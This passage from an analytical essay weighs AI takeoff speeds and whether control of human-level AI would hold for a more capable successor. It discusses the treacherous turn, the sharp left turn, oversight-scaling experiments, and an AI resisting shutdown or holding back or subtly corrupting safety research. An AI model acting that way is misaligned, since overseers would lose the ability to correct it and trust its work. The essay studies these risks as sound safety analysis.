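Researchers may get much more done without overall progress speeding up as much. In the documentation for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its staff thought the model made them about four times as productive, but estimated that this kind of help would have to be roughly ten times greater to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* disputes the estimate. It argues that if productivity means how fast each researcher works, a fortyfold gain would do much more than double progress, and about a fivefold gain would be enough to double it. The essay interprets a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying that doubling progress would take about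 an eightfold gain.

The dispute matters more than the survey result. If a fivefold gain is enough to double progress, a genuine fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to that point, but if doubling takes a fortyfold gain, it would have changed the overall pace much less. The fourfold figure is doubtful because it comes from people judging their own productivity. Technical workers in a separate METR survey estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

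### An outside test of research ability

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could take a research question through to a finished paper, which company figures on code don't measure. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate funds for computing, and access to the web. It could not look up the answers because the papers were not yet public. The researchers who had written each original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

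The agents did all the engineering without help, but neither made substantial progress on its question. The overall grades were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with ideas close to the human researchers' but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They finished with hours left and less than half their model budget spent.

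Other AI systems also reviewed the agents' drafts dozens of times and pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

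The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Blind review avoids this bias but has other serious faults. When NeurIPS ran its review process twice on the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes. An AI-written paper has passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be looser, and Chan and colleagues cite it as an early proof of concept.

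Two papers are a small sample, and companies have released stronger models since. But the result is direct evidence that a model in mid-2026 could do the engineering in AI research without being able to do the whole job. This unevenness makes it hard to define when a model is "able to automate AI research." The result is weaker evidence against a takeoff, because AI progress may not depend mainly on the kind of research tested. Agents have already beaten human experts at training small language models quickly, a task where a computer can score every attempt. Many small gains like these could add up to fast progress without any original papers.

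### How close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on Epoch's index adds about 9 percent to research productivity, short of the 15 percent needed for the loop to sustain itself. The loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the returns to software research, for which they used 1; the gain in research productivity per point; and the 6.5 points that the index rises when effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7. The gain per point must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

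The 9 percent comes from Anthropic's fourfold figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. A gain of 9 percent per point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points. The twofold gain at the top of METR's survey would give only about 4 percent per point.

The 9 percent average over 16 points can be lower than the recent rate. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the average over those points would have been 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The threshold could also be lower. With the highest estimate of software progress, the returns would be about 2.1 and the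 threshold about 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent average.

In another respect, though, the calculation overstates AI's effect, because people's work is only one part of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises the total effort only about 1.6 times, or 3 percent per point, which is below even the 7 percent threshold. The conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is therefore more robust than the gap between 9 and 15 percent suggests, but it still depends on figures that only the companies could supply. Chan and colleagues also accept this conclusion, but they expect newer systems to be approaching the threshold.

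### Forecasts of the human-level window

Most forecasts give a date for AGI but don't estimate how long the human-level window will last. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about this in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a survey of several groups with an interest in AI. They asked people to assume that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimates were a 10 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and a 75 percent chance within thirty. For the most cited AI researchers in the survey, the medians were 5 and 50 percent.

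AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asked a similar question in 2016. The median estimates were a 10 percent chance that AI would become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years, and a 50 percent chance within thirty. This survey started the count at a much more advanced stage, when machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The remaining progress should therefore take less time, yet respondents were no more confident that it would happen quickly. Many of them may not have thought through the definitions.

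In 2022, AI Impacts also asked researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion. According to this argument, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought the argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. All these surveys predate the systems that now do much of the coding at AI companies, so they are a limited guide to what to expect now.

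In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system would be able to build its own successor unaided. The two forecasts are compatible, because a system might build its successor unaided but take as long as people do.

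The AI Futures Project expects a much shorter transition. In its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), about a year passes between an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and a superintelligence. The forecasters estimated how long each step would take people working without AI, then divided by how much they thought AI would speed up the work. For example, a step that would take people twenty years would take less than ten months if research went 25 times as fast. Both estimates are judgements about research nobody has done, so the dates are less certain than their precision suggests. The year also begins when AI surpasses the best programmers, which may happen well before AI reaches human level in general.

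Chan and colleagues estimate how progress might change after AI has taken over all AI research. They start from the current pace, with training efficiency doubling every four and a half months, and use averages from three areas of AI research that imply returns of about 1.4. Each doubling would then take 76 percent as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times faster after about seventeen months. They present this as what would happen if returns stayed the same and nothing else held research up.

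The estimate is sensitive in both directions. In two of the three areas, the range of uncertainty includes returns below 1, at which progress would slow down. The averages also imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while economists usually expect it to less than double. Halving both exponents in the model would still give returns of 1.4, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

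Takeoff could also be faster than this estimate, which assumes that full automation brings no immediate jump in speed. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's computers could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than current models. If the additional researchers immediately sped up progress eightfold, which is Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, the seventeen months would shrink to about two. Sotala and Yampolskiy would call a takeoff of any of these lengths hard, but a laboratory could do far more in 32 months than in two.

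In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives reasons for caution about the most extreme versions of a hard takeoff. He shows that it is harder for growth to become infinite in finite time than recent economic models suggest. Growth can be faster than exponential without ever doing so. He also stresses how long each cycle of improvement takes. If every new model needs three months of training, a laboratory can produce only four generations a year unless it can improve models without retraining them.

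Some people who expected a gradual takeoff have become more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His warning is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. He may still expect a gradual takeoff, since people could lose control of AI during one if the systems were already dangerous enough.

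### Above the human range

The measurements support only part of premise 2. AI has improved faster since 2024 than before, but nobody has shown that its contribution to research can sustain an acceleration. Even if we knew whether it can, we would know little about how fast AI would improve beyond human level, because the measures depend on what people can do. METR cannot record how long a person needs for a task that no person can do. Epoch's index needs questions whose answers someone can check, and it loses precision once the best models get nearly all of them right.

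Computers can score some work that people cannot do, such as very long proofs or faster code. Those scores could keep rising after AI passed every human in mathematics and programming, but they would not measure how quickly it was improving at persuasion or strategy, which matter at least as much for control. Chan and colleagues also note that economists have tested the growth models on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates an intelligence explosion would involve. A laboratory that had just built its first human-level AI would therefore have to use trends that nobody had observed beyond human level to estimate how soon a transhuman one would follow.

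## Whether control holds as the AI becomes more capable than its overseers

Suppose that transhuman AI arrives thirty years after human-level AI. The collapse reading is then false, and a laboratory has decades to test its methods. But the laboratory still ends up with an AI far more capable than its overseers, so it needs the transfer reading to be true, meaning that the methods that controlled the weaker system also control the stronger one.

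People who expect AI to advance at a similar speed can disagree about whether it will stay under control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups, two of which expect automated research to produce a superintelligence soon. Supporters of the "dominance doctrine" think that whoever builds it will be able to control it and could use it to overpower every rival. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" think people will lose control of it.

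The size of the capability gap is separate from the speed at which it opens. Suppose an AI and its overseers start level on a single scale of ability. If the AI gains 100 points a year and the overseers gain 80 by using better tools, the gap reaches 400 points after twenty years. If the AI instead gains 480 points in the first year while the overseers still gain 80, the gap is that large after one year. An objection that depends only on the size of the gap applies equally to both cases. If the overseers in the first case also gained 100 points a year, no gap would open, however capable the AI became.

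### Options that nobody thought of

Overseers can block only the escape routes they think of, and a more capable AI may find others. They may be in the position of someone playing chess against a strong program, who can be sure of losing without knowing which move will do it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) makes a similar argument about goals. It says that a goal that looks harmless may be dangerous once a superintelligence pursues it, because developers cannot predict which strategies the AI will find.

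Overseers can do better by listing what the AI may do instead of what it may not. A list of forbidden actions fails if it leaves out one harmful action, while a list of permitted actions fails only if one of them has an effect nobody foresaw, so it should hold up better against an AI cleverer than the people who wrote it. But restricting the AI to outputs that people can check makes it less useful. An overseer can think through both possible outputs of an AI that may only answer yes or no to one question. Twenty such answers can form about a million combinations, and nobody could think through every possible ten-page design for a drug. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) point out in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that complete isolation would mean giving up the AI's benefits altogether.

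They also summarise Bostrom's other ways of limiting what an AI can do, some of which would hold up better than others as the gap between the AI and its overseers grows. Automatic shutdown triggers work only if people know which signs of danger to look for. Rewards work only if the AI expects people to recognise and reward good work, which becomes less likely as people lose the ability to judge it. People could run the AI on poor hardware or give it poor data without having to outwit it, but these limits work by keeping the gap small, so they are a form of capped development.

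Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, tried to show that no method of controlling a superintelligence could work. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human. Rudnick adds the premise that anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do must be at least as intelligent as it is. Given both premises, a system that a human could limit would not be a superintelligence.

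The added premise is doubtful. Rudnick discusses a fungus that infects ants, which are more intelligent than it is, and makes them bite down on a leaf high in a tree. Rudnick replies that the premise covers only superintelligences, so a case about ants cannot refute it. But if less intelligent things can sometimes limit more intelligent ones, it is hard to see why that should become logically impossible at a particular level of intelligence. Someone who cuts the power to a computer limits whatever is running on it. A superintelligence might foresee and prevent this, but whether it could depends on the situation and doesn't follow from a definition.

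### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that an AI whose goals conflict with its overseers' has a reason to behave well as long as they can stop it. He used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when the AI becomes too strong for them to stop and quits cooperating. Until then, its record may look just like a well-meaning AI's.

A laboratory learns less from an AI's good behaviour as the AI gets better at pretending. Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its AI is pretending, and that a sincere AI would pass its tests 99 percent of the time. If a pretender would pass 30 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of pretence from 20 percent to 7 percent. If a pretender would pass 95 percent of the time, a pass lowers it only to 19 percent. A good record at human level may therefore be weak evidence of how a transhuman successor would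 behave.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less worried. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They expect organisations to trust an AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. They add that developers can look inside a system, and that better AI helps people detect deception as well as commit it.

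A record of reliable work is weak evidence, since an AI pretending to be trustworthy would try to build one. Being able to inspect the AI's thoughts is a better answer, because no employer can do this with an employee, but it helps only as far as researchers understand what they find. MIRI argues that they understand very little, and that rejecting AIs with visibly dangerous thoughts during training may favour AIs whose dangerous thoughts are harder to see.

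A slow takeoff makes the treacherous turn easier to detect. An AI may start to plan against its overseers before it realises it should hide this, and its first attempts at deception will probably be poor. MIRI cites tests from 2024 in which models clumsily misled their evaluators, and worries that people will conclude from such cases that the behaviour is harmless. But if the takeoff lasted thirty years, researchers would have many clumsy attempts to study.

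Waiting is also risky for the AI. A laboratory would probably replace its models dozens of times in thirty years, and a successor might have different goals. An AI that expected this would have a reason to act early, even though it would then be more likely to fail and alert people. It would have less reason to hurry if it expected its successors to share its goals or was helping to train them. A slow takeoff therefore weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

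### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI gives a different reason to distrust good behaviour, which applies even if the AI was not pretending. He expects that some AI will start to perform well far outside the situations its developers trained it for. It might master physics, bioengineering and psychology without being trained specifically for its most impressive feats. He thinks its good behaviour will not extend as far, and calls this change the "sharp left turn".

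His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but they evolved hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish to have as many descendants as possible. That worked until people became intelligent enough to invent contraception, which let them satisfy their sexual desire without reproducing.

Soares thinks abilities generalize more easily than goals because many tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. When false beliefs lead an AI to make mistakes, training corrects those beliefs. Nothing similar pushes an AI towards the goals its developers intended, because accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal. He imagines a company that trains an AI in video games to let certain characters remove it from play, and concludes that the AI will accept being shut down. Once the AI can reason well about the real world, it recognizes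 that it can't achieve its goals after a shutdown, and it stops accepting one.

In a footnote, Soares says he does not mean recursive self-improvement, although that could be one cause of the turn. Humans far surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains, so his objection to transfer holds even if self-improvement is slow. But he also expects good behaviour to fail at the same time as abilities leap forward, which is a claim about speed. If both changes took ten years, developers might see the behaviour getting worse in the second year and retrain the system while it still let them.

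Evidence against the turn is hard to get in advance. Soares expects models to give good answers to moral questions before the turn, so he does not count such answers as much evidence either way. He accepts that sceptics will therefore probably stay sceptical until it is too late, and calls this an inconvenient property of his view. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing certain thresholds without a turn.

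*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, describes two main replies. Quintin Pope argued that humans became far more capable than other animals because they could pass ideas to one another much faster. Language models already learn from the ideas people have written down, so he sees no reason to expect a similar jump. Beren Millidge argued that goals may generalize further than abilities, because it is usually easier to know what one wants than to achieve it. Someone who doesn't know how to create a plague can still be against creating one. An AI that had learned such preferences could apply them to actions that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

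The review responds to Pope that progress takes more than sharing ideas. People also judge which ideas make sense, and they build on the good ones indefinitely. An AI that did all of this by itself would keep creating new options for itself, and nobody could have tested its behaviour on options that did not yet exist. The review compares the AI's developers to an imaginary designer who tests early humans in Africa, leaves for 100,000 years and returns to find ice cream, video games and contraception. The designer had seen a great deal of human behaviour before she left, but it had not prepared her for any of these.

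Developers don't have to leave for 100,000 years, however. Millidge's argument is much stronger if people take part in every step, because they can then say what they think of each new option as it appears. But keeping them involved is difficult. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who are optimistic about control, think that a system in which a person approves every action will usually either end up with the person approving actions without checking them or lose out to a less safe competitor.

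The sharp left turn is mainly a problem for alignment, because a barrier that never relied on the AI's goodwill is just as strong without it. But in the incidents of 2026, some barriers were open without anyone noticing, and the amount of harm depended partly on how the model behaved. A laboratory that in practice relies on both barriers and the model's good behaviour would lose the second safeguard in a sharp left turn.

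### The first critical try

In most engineering, developers build something, see it go wrong and fix it. MIRI argues that this will not work for a superintelligence, because many of the relevant problems don't arise naturally in systems too weak to be dangerous. Developers would have to solve them on the "first critical try", meaning the first time a failure would be beyond repair. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

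A laboratory could test a safeguard a thousand times on AIs that would have done little harm if it had failed, and the first AI that could do irreparable harm would still be a new case. This is true at any speed of takeoff, but the case is less new if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, because the safeguard will already have been tested on AIs of nearly the same capability. The physicists who built the Chicago reactor took similarly small steps, adding material layer by layer and taking measurements as they went.

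Taking smaller steps also means taking more of them. If twenty successive models each had a 5 percent chance of defeating their overseers, the chance that none would succeed would be only 36 percent. At 1 percent each, it would be 82 percent. These figures do not matter much if early failures are survivable, because people can learn from them and reduce later risks.

In a slow takeoff, the one-chance argument therefore depends on the treacherous turn. Suppose an AI's chance of winning a struggle with people rises from almost zero to almost certain over ten years. If AIs tried to win throughout that period, most early attempts would fail, and people would get many chances to control them. People would get only one chance if every AI waited until it was nearly sure to succeed.

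### What the undecidability proof rules out

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that perfect containment is impossible for a reason that has nothing to do with deception. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that a perfect harm detector would be able to do this:

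1. Suppose that a detector could examine any program and its input and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Choose any program T whose stopping is in question. Write a new program that first runs T, sealed off from the world, and does something harmful if T stops.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. The detector's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops.
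5. Since T could be any program, the detector would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable. No such detector can exist.

They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program at all, and conclude that nobody can compute how to contain it.

The proof is valid, but it applies to any machine that could run any program given enough memory, including an ordinary laptop. It also applies to people, since Alfonseca and colleagues themselves quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine". By the same reasoning, nobody can build a perfect detector of harmful bank clerks, but banks still control their clerks. If the result ruled out controlling a transhuman AI, it would rule out controlling a human-level one too, so it gives no reason to think that control works at one level and fails at the other.

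People can also settle particular cases without a general method. Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of busy beavers, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before they stop. No method can identify them at every size. When the paper was written, the longest-running program with five internal states that was known to stop did so after 47,176,870 steps, and researchers didn't know whether about forty others would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases and proved that no five-state program runs longer before stopping.

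The proof also sets a very high standard, since Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if a strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. It is possible to have a detector that blocks every program it cannot classify as safe or harmful, though it would block some harmless programs too. Engineers who mathematically verify train-scheduling software accept a similar restriction by using only programs simple enough to check.

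Alfonseca and colleagues reply that nobody could restrict a superintelligence this way and still use it against epidemics or poverty, because the superintelligence would need the state of the world as its input. This is a good practical objection. Nobody has a mathematical definition of harm that would let a computer check an economic policy. Overseers might instead verify a small program that limits what the AI can send out, without checking the AI itself. That is much easier, but it shows only that the limits work as intended, and an output they allow could still be harmful.

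### Whether the gap will become large

The objections so far assume that AI will become far more capable than its overseers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this because they compare AI with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which it will be more intelligent than those people. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They think people can prevent capable systems from acquiring too much of it.

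Narayanan and Kapoor also expect diminishing returns to ability. In chess, humans are so limited that a person working with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. They think few real tasks are like this. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the human forecasters work in teams with simple software.

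This could happen in forecasting, for example. Suppose a candidate's true chance of winning an election is 70 percent. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the forecast and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster would say 70 percent and score 0.21 on average, while someone who said 60 percent would average 0.22. Nearly all of the second forecaster's error comes from chance, and no amount of intelligence could remove that part.

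The prediction about persuasion is less reassuring for control. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise tests in which people give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. By their standard, an AI that raised more money than professional fundraisers would not refute the prediction. But an overseer could make a serious mistake without acting against their own interests, for example by granting an AI more access because they believe it will help them or their employer.

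Physical action has limits too. In Luuk's simulations, for example, intelligence improved the choice of experiments but did not shorten them. An AI without robots would also need people to build things for it. These limits would slow an AI that had escaped, but they would do less to keep it inside a computer system. Attempts to break into software are fast and give clear feedback, so luck and physical delay do little to narrow the gap between people and the best possible performance.

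Narayanan and Kapoor propose controls that fall between trusting the AI completely and having a person approve every decision. Auditors could test systems before and during use, and monitors could call in a person when something looks unusual. Developers could give each system only the access it needs, make its actions reversible and add automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to pay for much of this because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be profitable.

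*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replies that although some error is unavoidable, there is no reason to put the limit of ability at the human level. Research that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began around 1985 identified forecasters who outperformed the previous best, and later methods outperformed individuals by combining forecasts. At every stage, somebody could have mistaken the current best for the limit. The paper adds that evolution did not select people for getting the best possible score in a forecasting contest.

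This is a strong answer to anyone who puts the limit exactly at human level. It's weaker against a limit slightly above human level, which is all that diminishing returns require. The AI Futures Project agrees that forecasting may have little room for improvement. Neither side shows how far most of the abilities that matter for control could improve beyond human level.

The AI Futures Project also thinks control is most useful early on, while AI is close to human level. Even an imperfect control system could give people time to find something better, and in the group's own scenario a mediocre one helps humanity survive. The group compares using ordinary security precautions against a much stronger AI to using a good password against a national intelligence service. Intelligence agencies use good passwords too, but they also work hard to make sure their own agents are loyal, and the equivalent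 for AI is alignment. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but denies that people can control it without technical breakthroughs.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether control of a human-level AI would carry over to a far more capable one. The AI Futures Project accepts that the proposed controls might work indefinitely if AI remained as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Narayanan and Kapoor find the idea of keeping a vastly superior mind in a box "terrifying". They argue that no large gap in capability will open, partly because the overseers will have AI too, and they do not claim that control would survive such a gap.

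That argument depends on which AI the overseers use. If it is as capable as the system they are watching, they may have no more reason to trust it than to trust that system. If they use a weaker AI that they do trust, a gap in capability remains. Researchers have measured what happens when a weaker AI supervises a stronger one.

### Experiments with weaker overseers

The best-known experiment comes from OpenAI. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model as a stand-in for human overseers and a large one as a stand-in for a superhuman AI. Researchers were still using the design two years later, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes its three steps:

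1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the supervisor's answers, including its mistakes.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find the ceiling that the student could have reached.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

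If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. If it had recovered none of the gap, it would be only as good as its supervisor.

Burns and colleagues used a model at the level of GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4 on 22 language tasks. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models, and nearly 80 percent when they also trained it to be more confident in its own answers. GPT-4 evidently already had much of the ability it needed, and imperfect teaching was enough to bring it out.

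They gave two main reasons for caution. A future superhuman model might be very good at predicting human mistakes and so learn to copy them where a student in the experiment did not. The students had also read a great deal of human writing, which probably included examples of the tasks, whereas a superhuman AI will have no human examples of the things that only it can do. The results were much worse when the supervisor taught the student to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how companies train their models.

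The share recovered also depends on the size of the gap. In image-recognition tests reported in *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), the student recovered a large share when the supervisor was nearly as good as the student's ceiling, and steadily less as the gap widened. Even if the share stayed constant, the shortfall would grow with the gap, since recovering half of a 10-point gap leaves 5 points missing and recovering half of a 40-point gap leaves 20. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found mathematically that the main limits come from the weak supervisor and from what the training rewards. A student that trains too long on a weak supervisor's answers learns the supervisor's errors.

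None of these students was trying to mislead its supervisor, so the experiments are better evidence about teaching than about control. Other researchers have studied whether a weaker model can judge a stronger one's work. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises 2024 research in which this worked under some conditions but failed when the gap in capability became too large.

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, quantified the decline. They treated oversight as a contest and gave each side an Elo rating, the kind of rating used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9 percent of the available points. They measured how performance in four oversight games depended on a model's general ability, then calculated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer's general ability were rated 400 points below that of the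 model it oversees.

| Game | Success rate at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7 percent |
| Mafia (a game of hidden roles) | 13.5 percent |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0 percent |
| Wargames | 9.4 percent |

These rates already assume that oversight happens in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If five checks each succeed independently 90 percent of the time, all five succeed only 59 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues therefore calculated the best number of steps, and found that success rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger.

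Oversight was more than five times as likely to succeed in Debate as in Wargames at the same gap, so the form of oversight matters a great deal. Engels and colleagues also found that more general ability stops helping once a model is good enough at a particular game. Noughts and crosses is an extreme case, because a superintelligence could not beat a careful child who knows how to force a draw. Control is most likely to extend to transhuman AI if the overseers can arrange a contest in which greater ability soon stops being an advantage. Nobody has shown that they can do so while the AI does open-ended work.

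The games are simplified, and their success rates do not measure the chance that a real laboratory would keep control. A laboratory could combine several forms of oversight with physical barriers, and it might survive some failures. But the results are direct evidence against assuming that oversight that works across a small capability gap will also work across a large one, at least for methods that depend on judging the AI's work.

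A slow takeoff would help most with the ladder, in which each model oversees the next. If a new model arrived every year, people could spend that year testing it before relying on it to oversee its successor. With a new model every week, they would have to trust each one almost immediately or stop. But a year of testing helps only if it can distinguish a trustworthy model from one that is waiting for a chance to turn against them, so the treacherous turn is still the most serious objection when takeoff is slow. If people mistakenly trusted an early model, they would also be relying on an untrustworthy model to check the next one.

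## Using human-level AI to prepare for stronger AI

Even if no method for controlling a human-level AI would work on a transhuman one, controlling the human-level AI could still be worthwhile, because that AI could do the research that makes its successors safe. This is the strongest reply to the claim that controlling human-level AI is pointless, because it can hold even if premise 4 of the critics' argument is true and takeoff is fairly fast. It requires only that premise 5 be false, which is the premise that neither people nor the AI working for them will find a way to make transhuman AI safe in time.

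### From superalignment to "AI for AI safety"

OpenAI made this its official plan in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team under its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to build a roughly human-level AI that could do alignment research, then use large amounts of computing power to run it and work out how to align a superintelligence. OpenAI aimed to do this within four years and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that July. The weak-to-strong experiment was one of the team's first results.

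Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after it began, before anyone could find out whether its research plan would work. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised fifth. That promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, even the full fifth would have shrunk to 2 percent of the total.

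In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a broader version called "AI for AI safety". He argued that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour to improve civilisation's ability to handle the alignment problem. This includes alignment research, as well as better ways to measure how dangerous a system is and to hold back development when the danger is too great.

Carlsmith's version depends on a range of ability, which he calls a sweet spot, where AI can help a great deal with safety but can't yet overpower people who take precautions. Above that range, people depend on the AI's goodwill. Control extends the range upward, because an AI needs more ability to overpower people who guard it well. The range also extends downward as people find better ways to get useful work out of weaker models.

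An AI that understands computers, people and strategy well enough to solve alignment might also understand them well enough to defeat its guards, in which case no AI would be both capable enough to do the work and weak enough to control. But the plan can start with an AI that does only part of the work. A model that writes code and runs experiments while people choose the questions is already useful, and it can be much weaker than one that replaces the whole research staff. A human researcher is clever enough to plot against an employer but not to overpower humanity, so the job evidently doesn't require that much power, though a million copies of the researcher might have it.

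How long AI stays in the range depends on how fast it improves. Suppose the range covers 20 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If AI kept gaining about 15 points a year, it would pass through in sixteen months. At ten times that pace, it would take seven weeks.

### Where the cycle can break

The plan is a cycle with four steps:

1. A controlled AI does safety research.
2. People check the results.
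3. Developers use the results that pass to make a somewhat stronger AI safe.
4. The stronger AI does the next round of research.

The AI may not be good enough at research. In mid-2026, agents could do the engineering for an open-ended project but not the whole project. An AI with goals of its own may also deliberately hold back its best ideas or add subtle errors, since it may gain nothing from a method that makes its successors obedient. People might think it was trying its best at a hard problem. But an AI that expected its successor to have different goals might have its own reasons to warn people about that successor.

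People may also accept bad research. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as when researchers time a program to see whether it runs faster, but no simple test can show whether an AI will stay honest once it is far more capable than its overseers. In online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to solve alignment could also deceive people strategically, and that researchers would be very unlikely to tell its correct solutions from its incorrect ones.

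Even fairly good checking can leave people with mostly bad results. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are sound. If the checkers accept 90 percent of the sound ones and 20 percent of the unsound ones, they accept 90 sound proposals and 180 unsound ones, so two thirds of the research they rely on is wrong. Speed makes this worse because people have less time to check each proposal. Ryan Greenblatt has warned that events could move so fast that people are misled even about which code the AI ran.

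Sound research on one system may not apply to the next. As with the ladder of overseers, a mistake in one round can also corrupt all later rounds, because an AI that people wrongly judged safe would do the next round's research.

### How much work fits into the window

If AI makes safety research ten times as fast for three months, the result is 30 months' worth of work at human speed. If AI makes research only three times as fast but for three years, the result is 108 months' worth. To do that much in three months, research would have to be 36 times as fast.

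The short window looks even worse if part of the work has to stay at human speed. Suppose checking makes up a fifth of the original work and only people can do it. By Amdahl's law, the three months then give about 11 months' worth of research, and the three years give about 77 months' worth. Even an infinitely fast AI could do no more than 15 months' worth in the short window.

These figures are based on a window of fixed length, but the same AI also speeds up capability research, which shortens the window. Suppose transhuman AI requires another 9,000 researcher-years of capability research, and developers devote 10 percent of their total research effort to safety. By the time the capability research is complete, they will have done 1,000 researcher-years of safety research. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the work takes a tenth of the time, but the amount of safety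 research is still 1,000 researcher-years.

If σ (sigma) is the share of effort that goes to safety, then

safety research done = capability research needed × σ/(1 − σ) × (safety speed-up/capability speed-up)

If AI speeds up capability and safety research equally, the speedup doesn't change how much safety research is finished before transhuman AI arrives. That depends on how developers divide their effort. With 20 percent of effort on safety, they would complete 2,250 researcher-years of it in time, and with half they would complete 9,000. But if AI made capability research ten times as fast and safety research only three times as fast, the 1,000 researcher-years in the example would shrink to 300. Such an imbalance is plausible because computers can often score the results of capability research but can't score answers to some of the most important safety questions.

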